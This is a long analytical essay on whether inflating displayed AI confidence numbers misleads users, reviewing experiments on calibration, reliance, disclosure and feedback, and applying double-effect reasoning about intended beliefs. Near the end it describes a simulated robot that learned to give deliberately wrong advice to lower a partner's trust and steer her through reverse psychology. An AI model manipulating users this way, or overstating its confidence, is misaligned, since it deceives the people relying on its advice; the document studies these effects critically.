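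The user probably had a belief at the beginning too. De Wit and colleagues describe a theory in which behaviour starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with repetition. In her first weeks, the user presumably accepted answers in the 80s because she expected them to be right. Like the radiographer who set her own policy in January, she may now be acting on an old conclusion without reconsidering it.

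Learned cues also poorly explain the experiments that made adjusted confidence attractive. Participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments received no feedback, so they can't have learned the response during the session. They might have brought earlier associations, since a mark of 95% has meant "good" to most people since school. The adviser's marker on the slider might also have drawn their own pointers towards it. The group that always saw the marker at 95% did about as well as the group with the fitted function. This result fits either explanation, but it fits equally well with people thinking that the adviser was very sure and probably right.

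An experimenter could separate these possibilities by changing the meaning of the scale. After long training, she would tell users that the display now shows the chance that the AI is *wrong*, so that 10% is a strong recommendation and 90% a warning. Users who read the number as a probability would switch at once, apart from a few slips. Users who had come to treat a high number as a cue to accept the answer would keep accepting answers marked 90%, especially if they had to respond quickly.

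### Cognitive surrender

The best-known recent evidence that people follow AI without thinking comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton School paper. Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. Their three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants in total, including a small online sample used to replicate the first experiment.

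Participants worked on seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could use GPT-4o through a chat window or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the AI give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation in both cases.

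In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the AI, which they did on a little over half of the problems. The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. The table shows how often participants who consulted the AI gave the answer it recommended.

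| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: AI available | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Participants followed the AI's wrong advice four times out of five, so they don't seem to have checked it much. But the wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of unaided, so some participants would have made the same mistake alone and perhaps took the AI's answer as confirmation. Accuracy gives a better idea of the harm. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to the AI, whether or not they consulted it, got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one.

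The reliance threshold would also predict little checking. The AI was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone, and asking it took less effort than solving the problem. People with access scored about 51% averaged over right and wrong advice, so the AI helped them a little. Someone who accurately judged both her own ability and the AI's could sensibly have accepted its answers without checking. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender isn't inherently irrational. Their measure records only that a person gave the AI's wrong answer, so it can't distinguish a habit from a belief that the AI is the better choice.

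The time limit provides a rough test of habit, since people find it harder to hold back a habit when they are in a hurry. Participants with 30 seconds followed wrong advice about as often as those with no limit, though when they rejected it, they more often failed to find the right answer themselves. Thirty seconds is long compared with the limits that bring out habits in the laboratory, so the similar rates of following wrong advice are only slight evidence against habit.

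The effect of the bonus and feedback is stronger evidence against habit. Together they more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%, within seven problems. A habit strong enough to explain the original behaviour shouldn't weaken so fast. Participants also followed the AI's right answers slightly more often than before, so they hadn't simply come to think less of it. They seem to have started checking its answers. Shaw and Nave always introduced the bonus and feedback together, so it's unclear which was responsible. Even these participants followed wrong advice more often than not, perhaps partly out of habit, though they may just have been unable to spot the errors.

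People were also more confident when they had the AI. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77.0% with access and 65.3% without. The increase was much larger in Marcoccia and colleagues' film study, where confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when nothing was at stake, although the advice was nearly always wrong. This is hard to explain if people were only clicking out of habit. A participant who is 80% sure of an answer she knows came from the AI is 80% sure that the AI is right this time, which is a case-level belief in its reliability. She might have formed that belief after taking the answer, because the explanation sounded good or because the answer was now hers. Both studies measured confidence only after people had answered, so they show that reliance and belief occur together, but not that the belief came first.

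The results on trust have the same weakness. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a three-question scale of trust in AI consulted it more often. When they did, their odds of accepting its wrong answers were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. That is what the critics' premise predicts. But participants filled in the scale after the problems, and someone who had just taken most of her answers from an AI might have rated it as trustworthy to make sense of what she had done.

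The AI in these experiments displayed no confidence number, so the experiments don't show how people would have responded to one. They do suggest that a higher number could increase reliance more among people who sometimes reject the AI's advice, because those who already accept nearly all of it have little room to follow it more. In the first experiment, people who sometimes rejected the advice tended to score higher on a short test of reasoning ability. They are the users most likely to read 83% as a claim about how often the AI is right.

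## Which beliefs an adjusted number changes and whether they are false

An adjusted number may mislead a user who reads 83% as a claim about how often the AI is right. But critics still have to say what it misleads her about. A confidence number can affect her case-level belief about this answer and her system-level belief about overall accuracy. It can also affect two beliefs about the number itself:

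- Her *belief about the estimate* is what probability she thinks the system actually produced for this answer.
- Her *belief about calibration* is whether she thinks answers displayed at 83% are right about 83% of the time.

An adjustment can make one of these four beliefs true and another false, and so can an unadjusted display. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in photographs were blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. In the middle part of the experiment, they saw a neural network's prediction after each judgement. They knew that the network was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from human judgements. Another group saw the same probabilities after the researchers had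 stretched them towards 0 and 100% to match the network's accuracy. A third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Suppose a participant believed the number on her screen was both the network's own estimate and calibrated. She would be wrong only about calibration if she saw the cautious numbers, and only about whether the number was the network's own estimate if she saw the stretched ones. Few people would call the stretched display deceptive, so a false belief about what a system produced may not matter much unless it leads the user to misjudge something else.

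When participants later judged new cells alone, only those who had seen the cautious numbers had become better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, where 0 is perfect. They had begun far too confident, getting about 70% of cells right while giving probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% almost half the time. After seeing the cautious numbers, they gave less extreme probabilities, though they didn't learn which cells were hard to classify. So numbers that understated the network's reliability gave people more accurate beliefs about the cells. The researchers add that this doesn't justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. The experiment also measured these beliefs after the AI had been removed, so it doesn't show what participants would have believed while deciding whether to follow it.

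### Cautious and literal readers

Overstated numbers can have a similar effect. Suppose an answer has a 0.70 chance of being right, and the system's estimate is also 0.70. A cautious user starts at 0.50 and moves halfway towards whatever number she sees. If the display shows 0.70, she believes 0.60, which is too low. If it shows 0.90, she believes 0.70, which is correct, but she wrongly thinks the system estimated 0.90. A user who takes the displayed 0.90 at face value is wrong about both the answer's chance of being right and the system's estimate.

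| User | Number shown | Belief about this answer | Belief about the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.60 (too low) | 0.70 (true) |
| Cautious | 0.90 | 0.70 (true) | 0.90 (false) |
| Literal | 0.70 | 0.70 (true) | 0.70 (true) |
| Literal | 0.90 | 0.90 (too high) | 0.90 (false) |

The cautious user's belief about calibration depends on why she moves only halfway. She may think that AI systems overstate their confidence, and so expect answers marked 0.90 to be right about 70% of the time. That belief would be false if the display were calibrated, but the adjustment makes it true. Or she may be slow to change her mind, like the participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, who revised their beliefs about half as far as they should have. In that case, she may assume that the numbers are calibrated. The adjustment makes this assumption false, even as it corrects her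 belief about the answer.

If a user moves a fraction k of the way from 0.50 to the number shown, s, she ends up believing

b = 0.50 + k(s − 0.50).

To bring her to the true chance t, the designer has to show

s = 0.50 + (t − 0.50)/k.

With k = 0.5 and t = 0.70, this gives a displayed number of 0.90. A user who moves three-quarters of the way needs to see only about 0.77. For an answer with a 0.80 chance of being right, a user who moves halfway would need to see 1.10, which is impossible, and even a display of 1.00 takes her only to 0.75. The adjustment therefore can't fully correct her caution about the system's best answers, which are the ones she would gain most from following.

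Applying the same adjustment to everyone corrects some users and misleads others. Raising the display from 0.70 to 0.90 removes each cautious user's error of 0.10 but gives each literal user an error of 0.20, so the average error falls only if more than two-thirds of users are cautious. A compromise of 0.80 leaves the cautious user at 0.65 and the literal user at 0.80, so both are wrong about the answer. A designer who knew how cautious each person was could show them different numbers, but users would find out as soon as they compared screens.

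These errors don't always change what people do. Suppose both users have a reliance threshold of 0.65. With calibrated numbers, the cautious user follows only answers displayed at 0.80 or more. If the designer adjusts every number to suit her, she follows exactly the answers that have at least a 0.65 chance of being right. The literal user would have followed the answer with a 0.70 chance of being right anyway, so his false belief about it is harmless. But the same adjustment displays an answer with a 0.60 chance as 0.70. That leads him to follow it when he would do better not to.

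Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, which depends on a message's accepted meaning, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it. If the accepted meaning of "0.90" is that the system's estimate is 0.90, the designer lies to both users. The lie deceives the literal user about the answer. The cautious user ends up with a true belief about the answer but is still wrong about the estimate.

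Some people may read the number only as "fairly sure". If a user puts everything from 0.65 to 0.95 in that category, moving the display from 0.70 to 0.90 neither misleads her nor changes what she does. If her "fairly sure" starts at 0.80, 0.70 looks like a shaky guess to her, and the adjusted number gets her to follow the answer. This case best supports the idea that adjustment works like a translation, because she now believes that the system is fairly sure and that the answer is a fairly good bet, and both beliefs are arguably true at the original 0.70. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers also disagree about these categories, since some have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium.

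Such a user may have a more precise belief than she realises. If she is asked how many of ten such answers will be right and says nine, the adjusted number has misled her. If she takes in only "fairly sure", the designer could display those words instead and avoid giving a false figure to users who take it literally.

### Miscalibration that users don't notice

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured some of these beliefs in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in September 2025 as *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*. In their first experiment, participants adopted more of the AI's advice as its displayed confidence rose, but their ratings of trust did not rise.

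The 126 participants decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. "Calibrated" here means only that average confidence matched overall accuracy, a looser standard than having every number match. Participants received no feedback. They answered ten practice questions, filled in a survey about the AI, and then answered 30 more.

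Most participants with an underconfident or overconfident AI thought that it was calibrated. On a survey question about whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly. Random guessing would have given 33%.

Their behaviour differed much more than their opinions. Participants adopted the AI's advice 40.5% of the time when it was underconfident, 57.0% when it was calibrated and 69.6% when it was overconfident. Accuracy rose by 6.5, 11.9 and 7.2 percentage points respectively, so both kinds of miscalibration reduced the benefit of the advice.

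The overconfident AI led people to adopt more bad advice but no more good advice. When the AI was right, participants switched to its answer 27% of the time in both the calibrated and the overconfident groups, a figure that looks low partly because many already had the right answer. When the AI was wrong, they switched 28% of the time in the calibrated group and 41% in the overconfident one. The Stanford participants gained from exaggerated confidence, but their adviser on paintings was far better at the task than they were. Li and colleagues' AI was right 70% of the time, against 65% for people working alone, so people had much less to gain from following it more.

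Distinguishing the four beliefs helps to explain why adoption changed so much while trust hardly changed. The survey questions covered the AI's predictions, confidence scores and overall capability, so they mostly measured beliefs about its overall accuracy and calibration, not how likely participants thought each answer was to be right. Participants could have the same general opinion of the AI in every group and still think that an answer marked 80% was more likely to be right than one marked 60%. The critics' argument only requires beliefs about individual answers to have changed, but the experiment can't confirm that they did because it didn't measure them.

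### High confidence in wrong answers

Fregosi and colleagues studied the effect of confidence labels on individual answers. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI got half the puzzles right, compared with about 26% for people in a pilot study. Nobody told participants how well the labels matched the AI's accuracy.

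Fregosi and colleagues call a group of eight puzzles calibrated, because the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They call another seven miscalibrated, because it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On the remaining five, its confidence was medium. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles but only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. Fregosi and colleagues see this result as a warning about the Stanford approach.

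A system that marks ten answers 90% and gets one wrong is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but by this study's standard it is miscalibrated on the wrong answer. The miscalibrated puzzles also differ from an adjusted display in how their numbers are ordered. The Stanford function raises every number but keeps their order, so better answers still get higher numbers. In the group of seven, the order was reversed, which would hurt anyone who paid attention to the labels.

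The study gives better evidence of how strongly confidence affects people. Its index of how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice was about three times as high on the miscalibrated puzzles as on the calibrated ones (0.46 against 0.14). Its index of how often they kept a wrong answer despite right advice was nearly twelve times as high (6.29 against 0.54). Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

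Participants also rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. The researchers suggest that people may have sensed when the confidence didn't fit the answer, which would mean they had some grasp of calibration without being told about it. But they may instead have recognised some of the right answers when they saw them. The confidence label made a larger difference to their ratings, which averaged 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

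### Disclosure as a test

If a number affects reliance by changing beliefs, telling users that it is inaccurate should weaken its effect. Li and colleagues' second experiment, with another 126 people, repeated the first but told participants before the practice questions whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned after each practice question whether they had been right, and after the practice how accurate they and the AI had been. They again received no feedback on the 30 main questions.

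| AI's average confidence | Disclosure and practice feedback | Recognised the miscalibration | Trust in predictions (1–7) | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | No | 29% | 5.0 | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 4.4 | 44.9% | 7.0 |
| 70% | No | – | 5.2 | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 70% | Yes | – | 5.0 | 58.8% | 12.5 |
| 80% | No | 26% | 5.2 | 69.6% | 7.2 |
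| 80% | Yes | 74% | 4.4 | 46.1% | 8.0 |

Adoption of the overconfident AI's advice fell by more than 23 percentage points when its overconfidence was disclosed, although the screen showed the same numbers. This is evidence that the numbers had influenced people through their beliefs. Someone who treats 80% as evidence should give it less weight once she learns that the AI is overconfident, whereas a habit of following high numbers should persist.

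Users of the calibrated AI also read a statement about calibration and received feedback, yet they adopted its advice about as often as before. This makes it less likely that reading about calibration and seeing one's mistakes are enough to put people off an AI. Users of the overconfident AI seem to have reacted to information about it, which they may have got from the statement or from watching its confident answers fail.

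The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran them separately and didn't randomly assign people to receive disclosure. In the overconfident groups, 12% of participants had a master's degree in the first experiment and 36% in the second. The group that received disclosure also began with a slightly less favourable attitude to AI (3.3 against 3.6 on a five-point scale).

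Disclosure also did more than cancel the exaggeration. Both AIs were equally accurate, so if participants had only corrected the numbers, adoption should have fallen to about the calibrated group's 58.8%. It fell nearly 13 points further, and participants missed more of the AI's right answers. The disclosure's wording may be partly responsible. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from a stated 80% would think the answer 60% likely to be right, less than the 65% she could expect on her own.

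That can't explain the results for the underconfident AI. Its users read about an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so they had reason to follow it more. Adoption rose by only 4.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and trust in the AI's predictions fell. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI by social standards, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill. Disclosure therefore seems to have given many participants a true belief about calibration while making them underrate the system's overall accuracy. Some of the fall in adoption may also reflect annoyance with the AI rather than a belief about its accuracy.

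Disclosure can also create doubt in a user who has never considered whether the numbers are calibrated. She may start wondering when she reads the statement, and then follow the advice less. That would show that doubt can reduce her reliance, but not that her earlier reliance came from a belief about calibration. She may have followed the advice only because she had no reason not to, as a hearer may accept what people tell him.

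A better test would tell users exactly how large the adjustment is, as in the comparison with the fast watch. Researchers could give everyone an inflated display, tell a randomly chosen half that about 70% of the answers marked 80% are right, and ask everyone to estimate the chance that each answer is right. If the number works by changing what users believe about the answer, the informed users should follow answers marked 80% about as often as users of a calibrated display follow answers marked 70%. If they estimate 70% but still follow the answers much more often than the calibrated-display users do, something other than that belief is affecting them.

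### What feedback teaches

People who regularly find out whether an AI was right can discover that its stated confidence is inflated. In the *Learning to Trust* experiment, 200 people saw an AI's guess about which colour of moving dots was more numerous, along with its confidence, and judged whether the guess was right. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the confidence was the only clue. After each of 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time in every group.

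One group saw numbers that the researchers had raised by 1 in log-odds. For answers above 50%, this has the same effect as setting β to 1 in the Stanford function. In the first ten rounds, the group correctly judged 55% of the guesses and accepted 62% of the wrong ones. In the last ten, it correctly judged 87% and accepted 19% of the wrong ones. A group whose numbers the researchers hadn't raised finished at 86%, so the inflation did not reduce accuracy by the end.

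The researchers fitted a model of how participants translated the AI's stated confidence into a chance that it was right. At the start, the typical participant treated a displayed 50% as about a 65% chance. By the end, those shown inflated numbers treated it as about 13%. The researchers call the quantity that changed "baseline trust", but the AI was equally accurate in every group. These participants had mainly learned how to read its numbers, so what changed is closer to a belief about calibration than to one about overall accuracy.

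Participants found it harder to correct for errors in the numbers' direction than in their size. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants still judged no more than 60% of the guesses correctly in the last 20 rounds. On average, these people had stopped responding to the numbers. An adjustment like the Stanford one keeps the direction the same, so users should find it easier to learn.

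Learning would often be slower outside this experiment. In the experiment, the confidence numbers separated right from wrong guesses so well that someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of them correctly. If a display instead showed 86% for answers that are right 70% of the time, a user would expect about 17 of 20 such answers to be right and would typically see 14. A calibrated system would get 14 or fewer right about one time in 20, so she could easily attribute the shortfall to chance. She would also need to find out which answers were right and keep track of the number shown with each.

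Feedback affects cautious and literal users differently. A literal user who sees 0.90 expects nine answers in ten to be right, finds that seven are, and learns to discount the number. A cautious user already expects seven, so she keeps discounting as before. If the display were calibrated, she would see 0.70, expect six, find seven, and learn to discount less. With enough feedback, a calibrated display would correct cautious users without misleading literal ones. The adjustment could help most where people get no feedback, which is also where they are least likely to discover it.

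Seeing results should also improve beliefs about overall accuracy, since a user can count right answers whatever numbers appear beside them. But results don't reveal what the system estimated. If the system estimates 0.70 and the designer raises the displayed number to 0.90, a user who notices that answers marked 0.90 are right 70% of the time will probably conclude that the system is overconfident. Her belief about calibration is now true, but she is still wrong about the estimate and blames the system for the designer's change.

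People can also learn too much from bad experiences. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people judge whether an AI's answers to 60 invented questions were right and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. For one group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly, with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then went back to its earlier behaviour. This group then bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw the bad run. They also judged fewer answers correctly (78% against 89%), and their bets stayed lower over the remaining 45 questions.

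In another version, the bad run affected only mathematics questions or only trivia questions, and bets shrank on both kinds, though more on the affected kind. The smaller bets show that people became less sure of how to read the AI after its confidence had become informative again. They don't necessarily show that people thought less of the AI, because participants were betting on their own judgement, including when they judged that the AI was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the Stanford researchers didn't study effects over time. A moderately adjusted display would make some wrong answers look more confident than they should, though the experience would usually be milder than five confident mistakes in a row.

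### Users who know about the adjustment

A user who knows exactly how the designer changes the numbers can recover the originals. If every 0.70 appears as 0.90, she reads 0.90 as 0.70, and all four of her beliefs can then be true. She couldn't do this with the constant 95% marker in the Stanford follow-up, and would have to rely on the adviser's overall accuracy instead.

A user who knows only that some adjustment exists has to guess its size. She would be right that the numbers are not calibrated, but her belief about the answer could still end up less accurate than if she had not known about the adjustment. For example, a cautious user who already treated a displayed 0.90 as 0.70 might hear about the adjustment and discount the number again.

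A designer usually has to serve both people who know about an adjustment and people who don't. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which an algorithm picks out a few facts about a case for a person to consider. A naive person considers only those facts, while a sophisticated one also considers why the algorithm chose them. Guo and Spiess show that the best policy for sophisticated people can work arbitrarily badly for naive ones. Their algorithm reveals only true facts, whereas an adjusted display shows a false estimate, but a similar difficulty arises if a designer inflates the numbers and expects users to convert them back. Users who don't know to do this will take the numbers literally.

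How knowing about the adjustment affects cautious users depends on why they are cautious. If a user doubts the system itself, she converts 0.90 back to 0.70, moves halfway towards it, and believes 0.60 again, so the adjustment no longer helps her. If she was cautious only because she suspected the numbers were inflated, she can now correct them exactly and believe 0.70. A calibrated display would have given her the same belief about the answer, if she had good reason to think it was calibrated.

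## Whether a designer who aims at reliance also aims at belief

Suppose an adjusted number does raise reliance by giving users a false belief about an answer. A designer who targets reliance may still not be targeting that belief, though the critics conclude otherwise. People often cause things they aren't aiming at. A woman who drives fast to catch a plane knows she is wearing down her tyres, but that isn't her aim. The designer can say the same about the false belief. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over such claims, mostly using examples about bombing.

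### Ends, means and side effects

An *end* is what a person acts to achieve. A *means* is something she brings about because it leads to that end, and a *foreseen side effect* is something she expects to cause but that gives her no reason to act. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, separates side effects from what a person intends by asking whether the action would have failed without the effect. Barrett tried to free his Fenian friends from prison by blowing a hole in the wall, and the explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby. The hole was his means of freeing them. The deaths were a side effect, even if he was sure that people would die, because his plan would have worked just as well if nobody had.

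A designer can't show that a false belief is a side effect rather than a means by saying that she regrets it. In *Intention in Action*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Duff points out that someone who goes to the dentist reluctantly still intends to go.

The distinction is central to the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, and a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die.

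If a designer raises a number so that users will think an answer is more likely to be right and therefore follow it, the false belief is her means. If she raises it to trigger a habit, and users also happen to form a false belief, the belief is a side effect. Experiments on users can show how the number affects them, but not which effect she intended.

A designer can't show that she didn't intend to change users' beliefs just by pointing out that reliance could have risen through habit alone. Pruss (2020), in *The possibility test for intentions*, discusses a principle that seems to support her argument: if an action could fully succeed without some effect, the intention didn't include that effect. But an action fully succeeds only if it goes according to plan. Suppose a man poisons his rival's tea, and the rival dies of a heart attack before drinking it. The man gets the result he wanted,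 but his plan didn't succeed. Similarly, if the designer planned to raise reliance by changing beliefs, her plan wouldn't succeed if reliance rose through habit alone. We therefore need to know what her plan was before we can use the test to rule out that she intended to change beliefs.

Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They might therefore call a false belief a side effect when the adjusted number improves diagnoses but a target when it sells subscriptions, even if both plans work the same way.

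### Effects too close to the means

The designer might describe her means more narrowly and say that she only needs users to act *as if* they believed the number. Jonathan Bennett made a similar argument on behalf of the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead. Delaney (2006) replies in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* that the bomber makes them look dead by killing them, so killing them is still a step in his plan. Likewise, if the designer gets users to act this way by getting them to believe the number, producing that belief is still a step in her plan.

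Delaney finds a case of Mark Johnston's harder. An enemy in a fortress can see only screens that register nuclear explosions over civilian targets, and will surrender if explosions appear on them. The attackers need the explosions to appear on the screens, but the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender. The nurse who follows her clinic's rule is similar in some ways. She may also believe that "83%" means an 83% chance of infection, but if she would have obeyed the rule anyway, that belief contributes nothing to her reliance.

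Many people would still say that the attackers intend to kill. Philippa Foot raised this difficulty with an example in which explorers dynamite a fat man stuck in the mouth of their cave. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp quote her as saying it would be ridiculous for the explorers to claim they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. She thought some effects are too close to the means to count as side effects, but admitted it is hard to say how close is too close. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) also describes a criterion for closeness as extremely difficult to specify, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the problem remains unsolved.

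Bennett suggests that two effects are inseparable when an ordinary person can't conceive of having one without the other. For example, nobody has any idea how to blow a man to pieces and leave him alive. But it is easy to imagine someone following an AI without believing its number, as the sceptical nurse does. By this standard, reliance and belief are separate enough for a designer to aim at one without the other. The critics therefore have to show that the designer uses the belief as a means to reliance.

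Delaney's discussion of targeting suggests where to look for evidence. Tuna fishermen cast their nets over dolphins because tuna swim beneath them. Delaney thinks the fishermen can be said to intend to catch the dolphins, though they would rather not, but he admits that others may reasonably disagree. He makes a similar point about a pilot who decides whether to bomb again by checking whether civilians have died. If the pilot checks only to report to headquarters, the deaths don't guide what he does.

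A designer might likewise ask users how likely they think each answer is to be right, then raise the displayed numbers until their estimates reach 80%. She is using their beliefs to guide her design, even if she cares only about reliance. She would not be doing this if she collected the same estimates for a report and never acted on them. This fits Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as parts of plans that organise people's later actions.

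### A user model that leaves belief out

Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model to their participants that predicts how people respond to a displayed number without tracking any change in what they think of the AI. A designer can use such a model to choose the best numbers without learning whether they work through belief, through habit, or because users move their answers toward a marker on a slider. Her plan includes no step about what users think of the AI, so by Duff's test she doesn't seem to intend to change it.

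But the designer's goal already involves a belief. Participants answered by marking on the slider how sure they were, and the researchers chose the function that would make people confident in correct answers. Unless participants were only placing bets, the researchers were trying to change what they believed about the paintings. A participant who knows that the AI favours Baroque also knows that it is right if and only if the painting is Baroque, so if she is 86% sure that the painting is Baroque, she should be 86% sure that the AI is right. These two beliefs are much harder to separate than belief and reliance are, so anyone who aims at the belief about the painting comes very close to aiming at the belief about the AI.

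Designers can answer that the model rewards accurate beliefs and treats the exaggeration as a cost. In the simplified case from the Stanford paper, a woman who is 0.70 sure of her answer switches to a better one only because the display shows 0.81 instead of the calibrated 0.75. The paper's loss function gives these average losses:

| What she does | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps her answer, 0.70 sure | 0.99 |
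| Switches, 0.81 sure | 0.57 |
| Switches, 0.75 sure | 0.56 |

The plan would do slightly better if she switched without becoming overconfident. In this model, the display causes her to switch and she adopts the displayed confidence afterwards, so her overconfidence is an unwelcome side effect. But that order is an assumption. If a real participant switches because she has come to think the other answer is 81% likely to be right, the plan depends on her overconfidence.

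### Robots that steer trust

Some designers include the user's attitude in their calculations. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that plans its advice partly by predicting how the advice will affect a human partner's trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals in uncertain situations. The simulation represents trust as a number between 0 and 1 that rises when the robot's advice proves right and falls when it proves wrong. Trust therefore works much like a system-level belief about reliability, except that a failure counts twice as much as a success.

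The robot and its partner search 15 sites in a town. At each site, the robot scans for threats and recommends whether the human should put on protective gear, which is heavy and slow. The human follows the recommendation with a probability equal to her trust. The two trust-behaviour models differ in what she does otherwise:

- In the *disuse* model, she ignores the robot and decides from a less accurate report that the team received before the mission.
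- In the *reverse psychology* model, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance of a threat and the human's trust is one-third. With the costs that Guo and colleagues used for injury and lost time, the expected cost is about 60 if she goes in with gear and about 100 without it. Under reverse psychology, if the robot recommends gear, she wears it only a third of the time and the expected cost is about 86. If it recommends no gear, she wears it two-thirds of the time and the expected cost is about 73, so the robot gets a better result by recommending the worse option.

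The robot's advice also affects the next site. If a threat is present, the advice was wrong and the human's trust falls, for example from 0.33 to 0.29. She is then more likely to do the opposite of what the robot recommends, which makes her easier to steer with bad advice. Under the disuse model, the robot can't steer her this way because recommending gear always makes her more likely to wear it, and the simulated robot gave honest advice.

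Guo and colleagues then added a reward for recommendations that raise trust, largest at the earliest sites. The table shows the average results when the robot's sensors were accurate and its model of its partner was correct. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Human's behaviour | Robot's reward | Score, final trust (start at 0.33) | Score, final trust (start at 0.67) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse psychology | Mission only | −768, 0.22 | −798, 0.60 |
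| Reverse psychology | Mission and trust | −833, 0.35 | −801, 0.63 |
| Disuse | Mission only | −711, 0.48 | −700, 0.63 |
| Disuse | Mission and trust | −713, 0.48 | −700, 0.63 |

With a reverse-psychology partner and a reward only for the mission, the team did better when trust started low, and the robot's advice lowered trust further. The reward for gaining trust largely corrected this behaviour, but the team then did somewhat worse on the mission when trust started low.

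The mission reward didn't include trust, so the robot sometimes lowered trust as a means, but never as an end. When trust is exactly 0.5, either recommendation has the same expected result at the current site, so the choice depends only on how it affects later sites. The best policy is then to give bad advice, because failures change trust faster than successes do. At the last site, the robot may still exploit low trust, but it gains nothing by lowering it further because it has no more advice to give.

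This behaviour emerged from the optimisation without anyone planning it, and Guo and colleagues put the word "manipulate" in quotation marks and looked for a remedy. Someone who saw the policy and installed it anyway would be adopting a plan that works by lowering trust. The remedy also targets trust, but it rewards the robot for recommendations that turn out to be right, so aiming at a user's attitude needn't involve misleading her. These results come from simulation, and the evidence that Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology comes from interactions between people.

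### Help that adapts to reported trust

A system can also use trust to decide when to help. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing synthetic patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

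People's trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its answer on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore changed the AI's behaviour when a participant's last trust rating was below 5 or above 8. Each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

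| Trust | What the AI added | Effect at those moments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5 | A short explanation supporting its answer | People rejected right advice 13–31% less |
| Above 8 | Reasons why its answer might be wrong | People accepted wrong advice 10–23% less |
| Below 5 | "The AI is thinking…" for 10 seconds before its answer | Little or no benefit |
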